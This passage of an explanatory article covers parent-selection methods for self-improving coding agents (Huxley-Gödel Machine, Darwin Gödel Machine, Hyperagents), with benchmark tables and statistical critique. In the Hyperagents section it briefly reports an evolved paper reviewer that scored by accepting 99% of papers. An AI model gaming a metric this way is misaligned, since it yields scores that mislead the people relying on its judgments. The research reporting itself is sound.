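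Here *C*(*a*) is the final clade and *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves. This simple form assumes that the search correctly identifies its best agent at the end. The value depends on both the agent and how the search chooses later parents.

Nobody can know this value during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks passed by the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by the clade}}$$

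The estimate averages a clade's past results, while the definition concerns its best future result. A clade with one brilliant agent and nine broken ones would get a low estimate. To reduce this problem, the program gives more tests to agents that have done well, so they count for more in the average.

Wang and colleagues then measured how well different estimates correlated with the best score among each agent's descendants. They compared their method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always modifies its top scorer. For those two systems, the estimate was the agent's own score. For their clade estimate, they left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so the estimate used only the other branches. The weighted correlations give more weight to estimates based on more test results.

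| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score, Darwin | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade, Huxley | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score therefore predicts its descendants' performance only weakly, since a correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The clade's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because each row comes from a different search with a different family tree, and on SWE-bench most of the advantage disappears without the weighting. The researchers also calculated the clade estimate after the search, when the other branches had grown, whereas a breeder has to choose parents before most of those results exist.

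### Drawing a parent at random, with odds

The Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't simply pick the clade with the highest average. It uses Thompson sampling, an old method for choosing between options whose success rates are uncertain. For each agent, the program draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve over success rates from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1+\text{passes}),\;\tau(1+\text{failures})\big)$$

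The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few results has a wide curve, so it sometimes gets a high draw. The factor τ, which is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, starts at 1 and grows. This narrows the curves and makes the choice less random toward the end.

Suppose agents A and B have each attempted 10 tasks, and each has two children that have also attempted 10.

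| | Own result | Children's results | Clade total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 2 and 1 | 9 of 30 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 and 5 | 15 of 30 |

If the draws used only the agents' own results, the curves at τ = 1 would be Beta(7, 5) and Beta(5, 7), and A would beat B 80% of the time. With the clade totals, the curves are Beta(10, 22) and Beta(16, 16), and B wins 94% of the time. Halfway through the budget, τ is 2 and B wins about 99% of the time. In the real system, all four children would take part in the same draw.

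The program also decides when to breed and when to test. It creates a new agent whenever the number of task runs so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 runs, that allows about 55 agents and an average of 15 runs each. When it tests, it makes a similar draw from the agents' own results and gives the winner one more task. A new agent that fails its first few tasks may therefore get few more, whereas the Darwin system gives each new agent a fixed batch. The program also uses the agents' own results to pick the final agent, and uses clade totals only to choose parents.

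All three systems got 800 task runs and the same first agent.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stuck in errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley version beat the Darwin version by only two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. Its saving in computer time is much larger, but comes mostly from running edits and tests in parallel, without making them wait for each other. In the three-run comparison by Ren and colleagues, described earlier, the two systems also scored within about two points of each other on every test.

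In a longer search of 8,000 task runs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks that the search had never used, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite, the evolved agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same language model. The method can clearly produce good agents, but it is harder to tell from these results whether clade totals choose better parents than agents' own scores, because the system also changes how it distributes the tests. Liu and colleagues kept the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents in their Mendel Gödel Machine, so their comparison doesn't answer that question either.

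### The link to Gödel machines

The names of these systems refer to a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected success. Such proofs are out of reach for real coding agents, so the Darwin version replaced them with tests. Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove that a program with access to the true clade-metaproductivity could do what a Gödel machine does, under these assumptions:

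- Only the quality of the final agent matters, and nothing earned along the way counts.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it is tested or on what happened before.
- Finding proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.
- The machine fully knows how its success will be measured.

In this setting, the machine holds one parent and one child at a time and must keep one of them to produce the next child. It can never return to the one it rejects, so its final agent must belong to the clade of the one it keeps. The expected success of keeping an agent therefore equals that agent's clade-metaproductivity. If the machine keeps the agent with the higher value, or the parent in a tie, it makes the same decision as a Gödel machine with a perfect prover.

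The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. It applies to the true value, which nobody knows, and gives no guarantee for an average of past test results. It does explain why it makes sense to estimate how well an agent's descendants will perform when only the final agent counts.

### Hyperagents

Outside coding, there is little reason to expect the best performer to be the best editor, because getting better at a task such as reviewing papers doesn't in itself make an agent better at rewriting software. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both. In the earlier system, people had written the step that turned failures into requests, and no agent could change it. A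 hyperagent can rewrite its whole procedure for producing offspring, but the tests and the rule for choosing parents remain fixed.

The researchers bred hyperagents on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk, but in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median held-out scores from five runs of 100 iterations.

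| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers weren't in the required format. One evolved version that accepted 99% of papers was still right about 49% of them, so the meaningful part of the rise is from about 50% to 71%. An existing hand-designed reviewer scored 63.0%. Hyperagents clearly beat the unadapted Darwin system, but their lead over the hand-adapted one wasn't statistically significant. Letting the meta agent change replaced some human engineering but didn't clearly improve on it. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents reached 26.7%, slightly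 below the original system's 30.7%.

A further experiment separates an agent's own score from its value as a parent more cleanly than anything in the coding work. The researchers took hyperagents from the finished runs and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They chose these founders by the growth of their descendants:

$$G(i)=\frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,\mathrm{dist}(i,j)}$$

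*D*(*i*) is the set of agent *i*'s descendants, α is a score, and dist(*i*, *j*) is the number of generations between *i* and *j*. With a discount factor of 0.6 per generation, an agent whose two children beat it by 10 and 20 points and whose grandchild beats it by 30 has a growth score of (6 + 12 + 10.8)/3, or 9.6. The discount is there because a distant descendant's success owes more to the editors in between. Only agents with at least three descendants qualified.

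The transferred agents had a median score of zero on the new task. The researchers then gave their meta agents 50 attempts to produce better task agents, keeping the meta agents fixed. They also transferred each part separately.

| Transferred part | Median improvement after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

So agents that couldn't do the task at all had descendants that did it fairly well, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that writes changes. Among other things, these meta agents had built themselves a record of past scores and a memory for lessons from earlier generations. In one stored note, a meta agent warned that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers.

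Part of the improvement again came from learning the answer format, which the original meta agent mostly failed to fix in 50 attempts. The head start also faded when the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began with the original agent reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The transferred skill seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

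Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score on the two original tasks was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the agents' own rules, and 0.532 with the handwritten rule based on score and number of children. These differences weren't significant either. In every run, the hyperagents invented rules much like the handwritten one, which balanced choosing high scorers against choosing neglected agents.

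### The price of waiting for descendants

A new agent has no descendants, so the Huxley machine's estimate for it is just its own score. Testing its children would give better evidence, but in the Darwin system, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Testing three children would add about $1,050, plus the cost of writing them. Only 51.3% of children could still edit code, so an average parent would have no working child in three attempts about 12% of the time.

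Three children are also weak evidence of how good a parent an agent is. Suppose the children's true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points because some edits are better than others. The average of three then has a standard error of 5.8 points from the variation in edits and 3.7 from the 180 task results, or 6.9 combined. The parent's own 60-task score has a standard error of 6.5 points and takes a third as many task runs. The children's average is closer to what the breeder wants to measure, but it is no more precise than the parent's score.

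Older lineages also have an advantage if the breeder scores each lineage by its best member. When each agent is tested on 60 tasks, luck adds about 12 points to the top score among 20 equally good agents, as calculated earlier, but less than 4 points among two. Pooling all of a lineage's results, as the Huxley machine does, avoids this error. But as τ grows late in the search, a new lineage that starts poorly is unlikely to be tried again.

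Running tests in parallel created a bias in the other direction. Easy tasks finish first, so an agent's early results look better than its later ones. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks, after which their scores dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 results, but agents averaged 15 runs each, so many will have become parents before that.

Livestock breeders combine an animal's own record with those of its relatives, weighting each by how informative it is about the animal's genes. The Huxley machine's pooled total is a rough version of this, in which a distant descendant's result counts as much as the agent's own. It would be easy to add a discount for distance, like the one used to pick founders for the mathematics task. Finding out whether this helps would require running the same search several times with the same editor and testing schedule,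 changing only the rule that picks the parents.
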